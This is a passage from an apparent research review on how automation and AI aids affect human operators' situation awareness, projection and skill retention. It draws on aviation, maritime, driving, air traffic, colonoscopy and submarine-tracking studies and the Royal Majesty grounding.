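| --- | --- | --- |
| Aid on, questions about futures the display does not show | Worse answers than without the aid | Better answers |
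| Aid on, heavier traffic | No benefit to projection | A larger benefit, because there is more work to relieve |
| Forecast switched off without warning | Worse answers, at least briefly | Answers as good as before, because the officer was already thinking ahead |
| New scenario without the aid after months of use | Worse answers if skill has decayed, normal answers if the loss was momentary | Answers as good as before or better |

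The same officer could also gain on a busy afternoon and drift on a quiet night.

### What pilots think about when automation flies

Casner and Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in Flight*, tested whether pilots use their spare time to think ahead. Eighteen Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a simulated arrival into New York that required them to cross two points at set altitudes. They could let the flight computer manage the descent, or decide for themselves when to start down and select each altitude. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the task at hand, something else related to the flight (such as planning ahead), or something unrelated.

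Thoughts about planning made up 29% of the pilots' answers when they managed the descent themselves and 56% when the computer managed it. Thoughts about the task at hand fell from 50% to 27%, and unrelated thoughts hardly changed. The freed-capacity hypothesis predicts this pattern.

However, the pilots chose how much automation to use. They may have preferred to manage the descent themselves when they expected controllers to change their instructions, so those periods may have been busier for reasons other than the level of automation. Only 24 of the 144 answers came from periods when pilots managed the descent themselves. The planning category also included thoughts about what to type into the flight computer later, and the researchers did not test whether the pilots anticipated anything correctly.

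The pilots' minds also wandered more when the flight was going well. Unrelated thoughts made up 21% of answers when pilots were on course to meet an altitude restriction and 7% when they were about to miss one. They made up 25% when pilots had their hands off the automation controls and 2% when they were using them. Casner and Schooler conclude that pilots may use only some of their free time to think about the flight. UC Santa Barbara describes later research by the same pair in which pilots monitoring a flight without interruptions reported unrelated thoughts up to half the time and often missed events as a result. This supports the idea that freed attention goes to things other than the flight, although missing an event is a failure of perception rather than projection.

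### Pilots resolving conflicts

A study by NASA Ames Research Center and California State University Long Beach asked pilots directly about the future. Dao, Brandt and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of Automation Assisted Aircraft Separation on Situation Awareness*, analysed data from 12 airline pilots, after excluding five who had difficulty learning the tools. Each pilot worked through 48 scenarios of about three minutes in which their aircraft was due to pass too close to another. There were three modes:

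- **Manual:** the pilot reshaped the route on the screen until it was free of conflicts.
- **Interactive:** the computer suggested a new route, which the pilot could accept or change.
- **Automated:** the pilot examined the computer's route and had to carry it out unchanged.

After each scenario, the traffic froze but the display stayed on, and the pilot answered three questions about past, present or future conditions.

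Accuracy was about the same in the manual (72%), interactive (69%) and automated (73%) modes. The researchers had expected awareness to be worst in the manual mode because it demanded the most attention. But pilots took longest to answer in the automated mode, averaging 27 seconds, compared with 18 in the manual mode and 20 in the interactive mode. They answered only 58% of questions about the future correctly, compared with 78% for both the past and the present. The mode also seems to have affected answer times most for questions about the future.

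The slower answers are consistent with pilots no longer projecting how the situation would develop, but they may have a simpler cause. Pilots could look up some of the answers, and those who had just reshaped a route may have known better where to look. Every pilot also did the automated block first. Dao and colleagues checked for practice effects by comparing the two halves of that block and found almost identical answer times, about 26 and 27 seconds. But pilots were trained in the route tool only after that block, so the comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from the training.

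All three modes also displayed a forecast of where each aircraft would be up to 20 minutes ahead. The experiment therefore tested the effect of automating the choice of route. It can't show whether a forecast weakens projection, because no pilot worked without one.

### The ship simulator

The clearest fall in projection scores comes from a ship simulator study by Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues, *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?* (2023). Sixteen students, none of them trained navigators, took a small cargo ship through a Danish fjord. Each student steered one route with a joystick and let an autopilot sail another. Half of them also had a heavier load of side tasks, such as memorizing a four-digit number when a telephone rang. The simulator froze three times on each route for SAGAT questions, with two questions for each level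 of awareness.

| SA level | Questions | Effect of autopilot | Effect of heavier workload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | How many vessels are close, and of what type? | No significant fall (p = 0.089) | No significant fall (p = 0.249) |
| Comprehension | Where are you, and how much water is under the keel? | No significant fall (p = 0.238) | Lower (p = 0.044) |
| Projection | How far is the next waypoint, and how will you change course there? | Lower (p = 0.0001) | Lower (p = 0.048) |

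These tests are one-tailed, so they can detect only a fall in awareness. The effect of workload on projection would not be significant in a two-tailed test, but the effect of the autopilot easily would be.

Autopilot use and high workload each lowered the total score, and their effects added together. If the freed-capacity hypothesis were right, the autopilot should have helped most, or at least hurt least, when students were busy. The study found no sign of this, but it could have missed the effect with eight students in each workload group.

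Both projection questions were about the student's own route. The electronic chart displayed the distance to the next waypoint, so a student could answer the question about distance by remembering a number. Someone steering by hand has to keep checking the distance and the next turn, but someone on autopilot has little reason to. The lower scores may therefore be due to students ignoring facts they did not need. No question was about where another vessel would go, which is the projection that matters most to the harbour officer.

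Students using autopilot were worse at reporting how many vessels were close (p = 0.029) but better at recalling buildings and other structures on the shore. The researchers did not test the second difference for significance. If it is real, it suggests that some of the attention freed by the autopilot went to the shore.

### Drivers with time to spare

Driving research shows more clearly that automation frees capacity and that people use it in very different ways. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (De Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) combined 32 studies of self-rated workload. Average workload was 43.5% of the maximum in manual driving and 22.7% in highly automated driving, where the car controls both speed and steering. In 12 studies, drivers of highly automated cars completed 2.6 times as many tasks on an in-car display as manual drivers.

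The meta-analysis covers only workload and these display tasks. For situation awareness, de Winter and colleagues reviewed the studies one by one because the studies' measures differed too much to combine. Automation could improve awareness when drivers wanted to watch their surroundings or were told to. In one test of a real military vehicle, 12 drivers looking for objects along the route found 47% of them in an automated convoy and 39% when driving manually. Two simulator studies, one by Ma and Kaber and a follow-up by Ma, used adaptive cruise control, which controls speed but leaves steering to the driver. SAGAT scores rose from 68% to 83% in one and from 52% to 77% in the other.

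Drivers' awareness got worse when they turned to other activities, as many did. In one simulator study, people used a DVD player for about a third of the time in a highly automated car but only 3% when driving manually. On a test track, 8 of 30 people fell asleep in an automated car, even though the researchers had told them the steering might fail and they would have to intervene.

These results support both the freed-capacity hypothesis and the idea that freed attention goes elsewhere, depending on what drivers choose or are told to do. But most of the tests concern objects already in view, and the review gives the SAGAT scores from the two cruise-control studies only as totals, so the results are evidence about awareness in general rather than projection in particular.

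### Regaining awareness after automation

Hazard anticipation is a better measure of projection because the driver has to look for a danger that has not yet appeared, such as a pedestrian who might step out from behind a parked van. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared drivers who were always in control of a simulated car with others who took over 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a possible hazard. Drivers who were always in control detected nearly 40% more hazards than those who had four seconds. Drivers who took over needed at least eight seconds to anticipate hazards as well as those who were always in control.

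In a similar simulator experiment, people played a tablet game while the car drove itself. They looked towards 29% of the places where a hazard might emerge when given four seconds' notice, and 47% when given six. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) likewise report that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain situation awareness, although that figure covers awareness in general.

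Drivers take longer to regain steady control. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues had 20 people answer trivia questions on a tablet in an automated car until it signaled them to take over. After taking the controls, they needed another 15 to 25 seconds to return to normal driving. This delay is weak evidence about projection, because someone can anticipate well while keeping to the lane poorly.

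The drivers recovered within seconds, which indicates that the loss was momentary. They had stopped following the road, and once they looked up they could anticipate again without relearning how. Even a momentary loss can be fatal. According to de Winter and colleagues, in one experiment the automation failed two seconds before a bend, and none of the five drivers kept the car on the road.

### Whether the loss lasts

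The cockpit, ship and takeover experiments each lasted a few hours at most, too short to show skill decay. A simulator study of sixteen experienced 747 airline pilots provides some evidence about longer periods. The pilots had done most of their flying with a navigation computer, but flew the simulator without one. All had learned to navigate this way, but none still practised it. Their basic control of the aircraft was mostly sound, but they often lost track of where they were on the route and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, and only one completed the exercise without an error.

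Following a route resembles projection, because pilots have to keep the next step in mind. The pilots' errors also correlated at 0.56 with how often they reported unrelated thoughts. This could mean that pilots who stop following the automation lose the skill faster, but with 16 pilots, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.09 to 0.83. The study had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group that had kept practising, so some of the errors may have nothing to do with automation.

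Recent studies have tested people immediately after taking away an AI assistant. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems and gave some of them an AI assistant that already had the solutions. They then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control group.

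That comparison exaggerated the effect. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but not those who had reached three with the assistant's help. They corrected this in a second experiment with 585 people by testing everyone beforehand. The difference shrank to 71% against 77% but remained significant. People who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the hints may not explain the difference.

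A session of about 15 minutes is unlikely to have erased anyone's knowledge of fractions. The assisted group had missed some practice and may have been less willing to try, especially as there was no penalty for skipping a problem. An officer whose forecast suddenly disappears could well react the same way, but the result is weak evidence of lasting skill decay.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) illustrates how missed practice can look like lost skill. People who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The people who had not asked for help had improved substantially since the start, so the others may have learned less rather than lost skill. They may also have asked for help because they found the puzzles harder. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews similar experiments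 in mathematics, reading and programming and concludes that they alone do not establish lasting skill loss.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Researchers have run longer tests in medicine, on the detection of growths during colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI detection, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 procedures they performed without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

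After AI was introduced, the examination date randomly determined whether a procedure used it, according to the American College of Gastroenterology (2025), so endoscopists did not save it for difficult patients. But the comparison that matters here is between patients examined before and after the introduction, and they were not randomly assigned to those periods. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the main objections: the two groups differed in ways that affect detection, the study did not report how long the endoscopists spent looking, and neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly.

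A later trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used an AI aid. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
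| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The inexperienced group's detection appeared to rise, but the rise almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which endoscopist did each procedure.

The Norwegian trial is better evidence on lasting loss because it planned the comparison in advance and withdrew the aid completely. It does not rule out a modest loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced group is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, and several inexperienced endoscopists did few procedures in the last phase. The exposure to AI was also fairly short, at roughly 180 procedures for the average experienced endoscopist, and years of use could have a different effect.

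Even if a decline in colonoscopy performance were confirmed, it would concern perception rather than projection, because the endoscopist has to notice a polyp that is already on the screen.

### From steering to reading a fused picture

The evidence bears on unaided projection to very different degrees:

| Source | What the machine did | What the result concerns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* | Drove the car | Projection: anticipating hazards after taking over |
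| Müller-Plath and colleagues | Steered the ship | Projection of the person's own route only, possibly from memory of the chart |
| Dao and colleagues | Chose the new route | Speed and accuracy of answers, including some about the future, with the display on |
| Casner and Schooler | Managed the descent | How often pilots thought ahead, not how well |
| De Winter and colleagues | Controlled speed, or speed and steering | Workload and general awareness |
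| Liu and colleagues | Supplied answers | Arithmetic and reading immediately after the aid was gone |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Highlighted possible polyps | Perception after months of use |

In the cockpit, ship and driving studies, automation mostly took over a choice or an action. An officer with a fused picture still makes the decisions, so the loss of projection might be smaller than it was for students using autopilot. The harbour officer also never steered the boat, so losing the feel of the controls can't contribute to that loss.

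The findings on attention probably carry over best. Pilots, students and drivers all attended to other things when the automation was working well, and that tendency doesn't depend on steering a vehicle. The officer reading a reliable display on a quiet night has at least as much opportunity to stop paying attention.

Recovery times from driving apply less well to the officer. Eight seconds is long for a driver, but a boat at 10 m/s covers only 80 m in that time. But the officer may have thirty vessels to take in, while a driver has one stretch of road. At eight seconds per vessel, rebuilding the picture would take four minutes, longer than a boat 2 km away needs to reach the site. The actual time could be much lower, since most vessels in a ferry lane need only a glance.

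Direct evidence on displayed forecasts is limited to short experiments, such as those with cockpit alerts and air traffic conflict aids. In these, wrong or incomplete advice made controllers worse at detecting conflicts but did not harm pilots' estimates. Nobody seems to have given one group of operators a forecast for months, kept a similar group working without it, and then tested both on new scenarios with only the tracks visible. So far, the 747 pilots' navigation errors are probably the best reason to suspect that projection skill decays, but they are not strong evidence.

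## From a fused picture to a recommended action

When the system shows only a fused picture, the officer decides on the response and carries it out. If the system also displays "send patrol launch", or sends the launch itself, it takes over part of that work, and its degree of automation rises. According to the lumberjack effect, named for the way taller trees fall harder, this should improve performance on ordinary watches and worsen it when the system fails.

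The system can fail in two ways. It may break down, in which case the officer knows they have to return to manual work. Or it may keep running but give wrong advice, which the officer first has to notice. Some experiments find that only one of these failures harms performance.

### The 2014 meta-analysis

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

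Degree of automation depends on both stage and authority, so some pairs of systems can't be clearly ranked. For example, one harbour system might merge all reports into single symbols and hide the raw data, but never suggest a response. Another might show the radar and camera reports side by side and list possible responses. The first does more of the analysis, but the second reaches a later stage, so neither counts as more automated. None of the 18 experiments compared systems that differ in this way.

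Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the team worked with ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result, treating conditions as tied if they did not differ significantly. They then calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau:

τ = (C − D) / √[N(N − T)],

where N is the number of pairs of conditions, C is the number of pairs in which more automation went with a better result, D is the number in which it went with a worse one, and T is the number of pairs with tied results.

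For example, suppose one group of officers uses separate sensor displays, a second uses a fused picture, and a third uses a fused picture with recommended responses. After a breakdown, the third group is significantly slower than the other two, which do not differ significantly. Of the three pairs of groups, two show worse performance with more automation and one is a tie, so τ = −2/√(3 × 2), or about −0.82. The value would be the same whether the third group was slower by two seconds or two minutes. If the experiment was too small to find any significant difference, it would count as zero.

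The team averaged these figures across experiments and tested whether each average differed from zero in the expected direction.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | One-tailed p | Approximate two-tailed p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Return to manual | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

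The benefit to routine performance is well supported. The two drawbacks are less certain, since neither would be significant in a two-tailed test. The results of the individual experiments imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.69 to 0.02 for return-to-manual performance and −0.66 to 0.07 for situation awareness (SA). A one-tailed test is defensible because the team had predicted the direction, but SA improved with more automation in two of the eleven experiments that measured it. Five found a loss and four found no effect.

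Self-rated workload fell as automation increased, with an average correlation of −0.24. The published p-value is 0.056, but the published test statistic of −1.28 for 12 experiments corresponds to a one-tailed p of about 0.11, so the evidence is weaker than reported.

The SA figure doesn't show which level of awareness suffered. It combines SAGAT scores and self-ratings with indirect signs, such as following wrong advice or missing a problem the automation failed to announce. An officer can know where the boat is and where it is heading, and still obey a recommendation to stand down because the system is usually right. In the meta-analysis, that would count as a loss of awareness, although the officer's mistake was to trust the system too much.

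### The boundary between analysis and action

Onnasch and her colleagues then looked for what made the costs larger, and proposed a critical boundary between automation that gathers and analyses information and automation that helps select or carry out an action. Their explanation extends the active-processing account to the choice of actions.

In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68 and the correlation with return-to-manual performance reached −0.90. This evidence suggests that a recommended response would be much riskier than a fused picture, which would be fairly safe.

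However, only two of the six experiments tested return to manual. Their correlations were −0.82 and −1, averaging about −0.91. Both came from the same three researchers in Berlin, two of whom also worked on the meta-analysis. The average correlation for return to manual in the other seven experiments is only −0.17. The team also identified the boundary after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new data.

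Three of the six experiments measured SA. One found a loss and two found no effect, and the average effect was −0.24. This loss is slightly smaller than the average loss across all eleven SA experiments, so the meta-analysis gives no sign that awareness drops more sharply at the boundary.

Another of the six studies is better evidence for the boundary, although it tested wrong advice rather than a breakdown. In 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder had 27 pilots fly simulated approaches in icing conditions. One group had no aid, another had a status display showing where ice was forming, and a third had a command display saying what to do. Both aids helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots who had them did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display.

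*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a later experiment on weapons release and makes a similar recommendation from weaker evidence, that the final release be left to the pilot. Participants responded faster on a monitoring task when automation located and identified the target but the pilot controlled the weapon than they did with full automation. Faster monitoring may mean that pilots would also notice a failure sooner, but it is only indirect evidence of how well they would take over.

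### Submarine tracking

The submarine experiments at the University of Western Australia test the boundary with a task much closer to the harbour officer's work. Participants track the location and heading of surrounding vessels, classify them, mark their closest point of approach and dive when necessary. Marking the closest point of approach is a form of projection.

In three experiments published by Stephanie Chen, Troy Visser, Shayne Loft and a colleague in 2017, automation helped participants acquire and analyse information but made no decisions. When it ran continuously, it improved performance and reduced workload, but participants had lower SA than without automation. Their SA was lower even when they could switch the automation on and off themselves. Automation also harmed performance on an unassisted task that drew on similar information.

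These losses of awareness occurred before the supposed boundary, yet participants showed no significant performance deficit when they returned to manual work. If lower awareness causes poor performance after a breakdown, their performance should have dropped too. Perhaps the awareness questions covered facts that participants could quickly reread from the display when they needed them.

*Training SONAR spatial interpretation using virtual reality* describes assistance lines in this task that helped people identify vessels' behaviour from a plot of bearing against time. It also reports that the results varied with experimental design. For example, the lines did not always improve participants' judgements of closest approach. They may therefore have helped projection less reliably than the general gain in performance suggests.

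In a 2020 experiment, Tatasciore, Loft and colleagues compared a low degree of automation, which supported information acquisition and analysis, with a high degree, which recommended decisions. The low degree moderately improved performance but impaired SA. The high degree improved performance more and lowered workload, without impairing SA further. Late in the task, the experimenters either removed the automation or made it give incorrect advice. Participants could return to manual work after losing either degree of automation, and they also coped when the high degree gave incorrect advice.

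Moving from analysis to recommendation thus brought benefits without the predicted extra drawbacks. This is evidence against a sharp boundary between the two, at least when people can still see the information they need and have recently practised the manual method.

*Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022) compared automation that recommended an action with automation that carried it out. Recommendations improved performance on the automated task and lowered workload, but participants did worse on a task they still had to do themselves. When the machine carried out the action, workload also fell, and participants' performance on the other task, their SA and their performance after returning to manual control were no worse than with no automation. One possible reason is that participants spent time checking each recommendation but left the machine alone when it acted by itself.

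Late in the task, the automation began misclassifying vessels. Participants were less likely to detect this when the automation acted on its classifications than when it only recommended them. Immediately after the failure, they also classified vessels less accurately than people who had worked without automation.

The harm was therefore mainly to participants' ability to notice that the machine had failed. Their return-to-manual scores show that they could still do the work by hand, but this didn't help while they believed the machine was doing it correctly. Similarly, a harbour officer whose system wrongly stands the launch down may be able to work out when the boat will arrive but have no reason to do so.

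### Sethumadhavan's air traffic study

Air traffic experiments also cast doubt on where the boundary lies. *Effects of Automation Types on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness and Performance* (Sethumadhavan, 2009) compared collision detection aids for each of the four stages. When the aids were unreliable, the groups with aids for the three later stages detected collisions more slowly than the information acquisition group.

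In this study, the disadvantage had already appeared at the analysis stage, where most data fusion takes place. But each participant used one kind of automation, and no group worked without any, so the study can't show whether people using the analysis aid did worse than they would have with no aid. They may only have missed a benefit that the acquisition aid provided.

The dissertation behind the study, *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, assessed awareness by how much participants monitored attributes of the aircraft. Awareness of altitude and destination statistically accounted for the slower detection. Two aircraft whose paths cross on the screen will not collide if they are at different altitudes, so someone who has not checked the altitudes can't tell which crossings are dangerous, however good they are at projecting. The delay may therefore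 have started as a loss of perception.

That explanation is plausible, but the analysis can't rule out a common cause. Participants who trusted the automation more may have checked altitudes less and also waited longer before looking for collisions. In that case, knowing the altitudes better might not by itself have made them faster.

Sethumadhavan also tested whether experiencing one automation failure would make people more careful, as General Aviation News (2009) quotes her as saying she expected. She had participants complete another scenario in which the automation failed. The groups with higher levels of automation still had lower awareness and took longer to detect the second failure, so the first had apparently not changed how they watched the traffic.

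### When highlighting fails

Two recent experiments compared highlighting with automatic action, and together they show an advantage and a danger of stopping at highlighting. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students looked for aircraft that would pass too close to each other. For half of them, the automation highlighted every pair at the same height on converging paths, which included both real conflicts and near misses. These students had to project how far apart the aircraft would be and decide whether to intervene. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts by sending one aircraft higher.

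Both systems missed six of the 30 conflicts. Students who were used to automatic resolution took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve a conflict the system missed than those who were used to highlighting. In that time, an aircraft travelling at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles, roughly a third of the required 5-mile separation. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of missed conflicts they resolved.

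The slower responses fit the lumberjack effect. They may also reflect practice, since students with highlighting had projected and resolved conflicts throughout, while the others did so only when the machine failed. The study did not measure SA, so it can't show whether a loss of awareness caused the delay.

The study did measure workload, and the results go against the idea that automation causes trouble mainly by leaving people with too little to do. Each one-point rise in a student's workload rating above their own average was associated with 1.75 times lower odds of resolving a missed conflict, and automatic resolution did not significantly reduce workload. Students may therefore have missed conflicts because they were busy accepting aircraft into the sector and handing them over.

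*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues, 2025) used a similar task, but the automation failed only once. The 192 participants worked with highlighting, automatic resolution, or both.

| Automation available | What failed | Share who missed the failure, compared with resolution alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resolution alone | Resolution | Baseline |
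| Highlighting alone | Highlighting | 42 percentage points higher |
| Both | Resolution only | 8 points lower |
| Both | Both | 15 points higher |

The less automated system led to far more missed failures than the one that acted on its own, which reverses the expected order. If the groups were equal in size, each had 48 people, and the 95% margin of error for a difference between two groups is at most 20 percentage points. The 42-point gap is well above that, but the smaller differences are less certain.

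Bowden and colleagues think participants relied too heavily on the highlighting to direct their attention. When both systems were available and only resolution failed, the highlighting drew attention to the problem, and participants detected it 23.6 seconds sooner than with resolution alone.

Griffiths and colleagues may have found no such disadvantage for highlighting because their automation failed more often. It missed one conflict in five, so students had repeated reminders to check pairs that it had not marked. The harbour officer is probably more like Bowden's participants. If the fused picture highlights every suspicious boat for months, the officer has little reason to examine the others and may miss the first one it fails to highlight, which could have serious consequences.

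### Professionals in realistic control rooms

Most of these experiments used students who had learned a simplified task within hours. Jamieson and Skraaning argued in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that such results give little guidance for complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis had participants other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning presented the results of those four with a result of their own, converted to the same rank correlations.

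| Participants and task | Routine performance | Return to manual | SA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military personnel working outside their expertise, routing drones | −0.82 | Not tested | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel, supervising several drones | 0 | Not tested | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers, detecting conflicts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots, handling icing | +1 | Not tested | Not tested |
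| Licensed nuclear operators, running a simulated plant | 0 | Not tested | +1 |

None of the four experiments that measured SA found a loss, and the nuclear operators' awareness improved as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that degree of automation predicts little in complex work. They suspect that the concept itself is the problem and that more detailed versions of it would not help. They cite a US aviation report that found several airlines had abandoned rigid levels of automation, because pilots combine features such as the autopilot and autothrottle in ways that do not form a single scale.

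They are right that the evidence from professionals is thin, but that also limits their conclusion. Only one of the five experiments tested return to manual. A zero in the table means only that an experiment found no significant difference. The table also omits the icing study's most relevant result, that wrong commands badly hurt performance, because the meta-analysis did not count wrong advice as return to manual.

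Jamieson and Skraaning published a fuller account of the nuclear study in 2019. A computerized system helped operators carry out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, and the researchers compared one manual condition with three degrees of automation. They found no support for the lumberjack effect and wrote that it had "little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

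In a 2020 reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues objected mainly that the automation never failed. In the scenario the study treated as a failure, a plant valve would not close, but the procedure system kept working. Operators would naturally handle a faulty valve at least as well with a good assistant as without one. The harbour equivalent would be testing how officers respond when the boat turns while the fused picture is working perfectly.

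The test is still useful because boats change course more often than displays fail. It shows that automation does not necessarily make professionals worse at handling a surprise in the plant itself, but it provides little evidence of what they would do if the procedure system became unavailable or recommended the wrong step.

The reply also objects to the measure of SA, for which operators judged how important various plant parameters were in a given state. An operator could know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The measure may capture part of comprehension and general knowledge of the plant, but it doesn't test perception of current values or projection of future ones. The reported improvement in SA is therefore weak evidence that operators were better able to anticipate what would happen.

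Wickens and colleagues give more weight to the operators' own ratings, in which they reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. These ratings deserve some attention, since experienced operators may notice that they are following a procedure less closely. But self-ratings are generally a poor guide to what people know, and the operators' performance in this study did not get worse. With eight crews in each condition, though, the experiment may have been too small to detect a decline.

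According to the reply, the 2019 paper could not fully test the lumberjack effect because it had no measure of routine performance. But Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 table gives a zero for routine performance in what appears to be the same experiment. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still an open question whether the effect occurs in real workplaces. To settle it, researchers would need to measure professionals' performance before and after the automation they are using itself fails.

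### Forecasts of one's own options

The boundary is hardest to locate when the machine forecasts what will happen under each of the officer's possible responses. Suppose the boat has just turned towards the site from 10.05 km away at 10 m/s. The patrol launch can travel at 15 m/s, so the two approach each other at 25 m/s. If the officer waits w seconds before sending the launch, it will meet the boat at a distance from the site of

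d = (10,050 − 10w) × 15/25 metres.

The display might show three options:

| Response | Distance from the site when the launch meets the boat |
| --- | --- |
| Send the launch now | 6.0 km |
| Wait 5 minutes | 4.2 km |
| Wait 10 minutes | 2.4 km |

Calculating these distances is information analysis in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's scheme, because the machine extrapolates motion but does not recommend an option. The officer still has to weigh the extra distance against the chance that the boat will turn away and the launch will make a wasted trip.

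Suppose the designers colour an option green if the launch will meet the boat at least 5 km from the site, and red otherwise. Only "send the launch now" is green. The colours don't change the calculation, but most officers would read the display as a recommendation. If the limit were 4 km, two options would be green and the officer would still have to choose between them. Whether the same forecast reads as a recommendation can therefore depend on a limit that the officer may never see.

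It also matters whether the officer or the machine proposes the options. In 1994, Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy compared flight-planning tools that evaluated routes sketched by pilots with one that could also propose a route. The computer's proposal strongly influenced pilots, even in a case where it was poor. An officer who asks "what if I wait five minutes?" has begun to think ahead before the machine checks the idea, while one who receives a ranked list may consider only the options on it and never think of hailing the boat by radio first.

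The conflict probe that Willems and Heiney tested worked largely in the first way, because controllers could try out their own plans. But it did not reliably protect awareness, since controllers with the full set of tools rated their awareness of potential violations lower in heavy traffic, even though the probe's main purpose was to predict violations.

In *Situation Awareness Implications of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing*, David Kaber's group classed information analysis and decision making as higher-order functions, and information acquisition and action implementation as lower-order ones, which differs from how Onnasch and her colleagues grouped the stages. Under Kaber's grouping, it matters less whether a forecast of options counts as analysis or as a recommendation, because the officer has to read and evaluate it either way. This grouping fits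 the finding that recommendations hurt submarine participants' other work while automatic action did not, but it doesn't explain why the same participants were worse at noticing a failure when the machine acted by itself.

For the harbour officer, the most serious problem with the table of options may be that all its distances depend on the same assumption, that the boat keeps travelling at 10 m/s. If it speeds up to 15 m/s as soon as it turns, waiting five minutes means meeting it only 2.8 km from the site instead of 4.2 km. An officer who compared only the three rows could choose sensibly among them without realizing that all three distances were wrong.

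## Accidents in which an automated picture misled or was misread

Experimenters choose when the automation fails and know exactly what it got wrong, while accident investigators have to work out both afterwards. But the investigators are studying professionals with lives at stake. In each of the three cases below, the crew misunderstood the current situation and so wrongly predicted what would happen. In at least two, that prediction then seems to have affected what the crew noticed.

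### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. At 22:25 the next evening it ran aground 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island with 1,509 people on board, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the trouble began 52 minutes after departure, when the GPS antenna cable came loose.

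Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's compass and speed log. These estimates did not include sideways drift from wind and current. The 17-mile error built up over about 33.5 hours, a drift of only half a knot, so the ship seemed to be behaving normally.

The receiver chirped for one second, then displayed "SOL" (invalid satellite solution) and "DR" (dead reckoning) for the rest of the voyage. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) reconstruct the accident from the crew's point of view in *On Your Watch*, and note that these letters were about a sixth of the size of the position figures, on a small screen behind a curtain at the chart table. The main console did not show the change. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to check that marking, so the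 map on the radar screen kept showing the ship within 200 metres of its planned track.

The autopilot had an alarm for bad positions, which sounded if the receiver's position and the autopilot's own dead-reckoned estimate were more than 200 metres apart. Once the satellite signal was gone, both estimates relied on the same compass and speed log, so they agreed while the ship drifted west. Their agreement added no evidence that the position was correct, just as counting a radar report twice adds no evidence.

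The fault began in the equipment, and the officers' first error was one of perception. All of them knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant, but none noticed the letters before the grounding. They therefore misunderstood the map, taking an estimated position for a measured one. They also plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but using coordinates from the same receiver, so the chart was bound to match the screen.

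A Loran-C, an independent radio navigation receiver, was close by and showed the correct position when the master had it checked after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions about a mile apart. His account is hard to believe because the error was probably well over 10 miles by then. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking.

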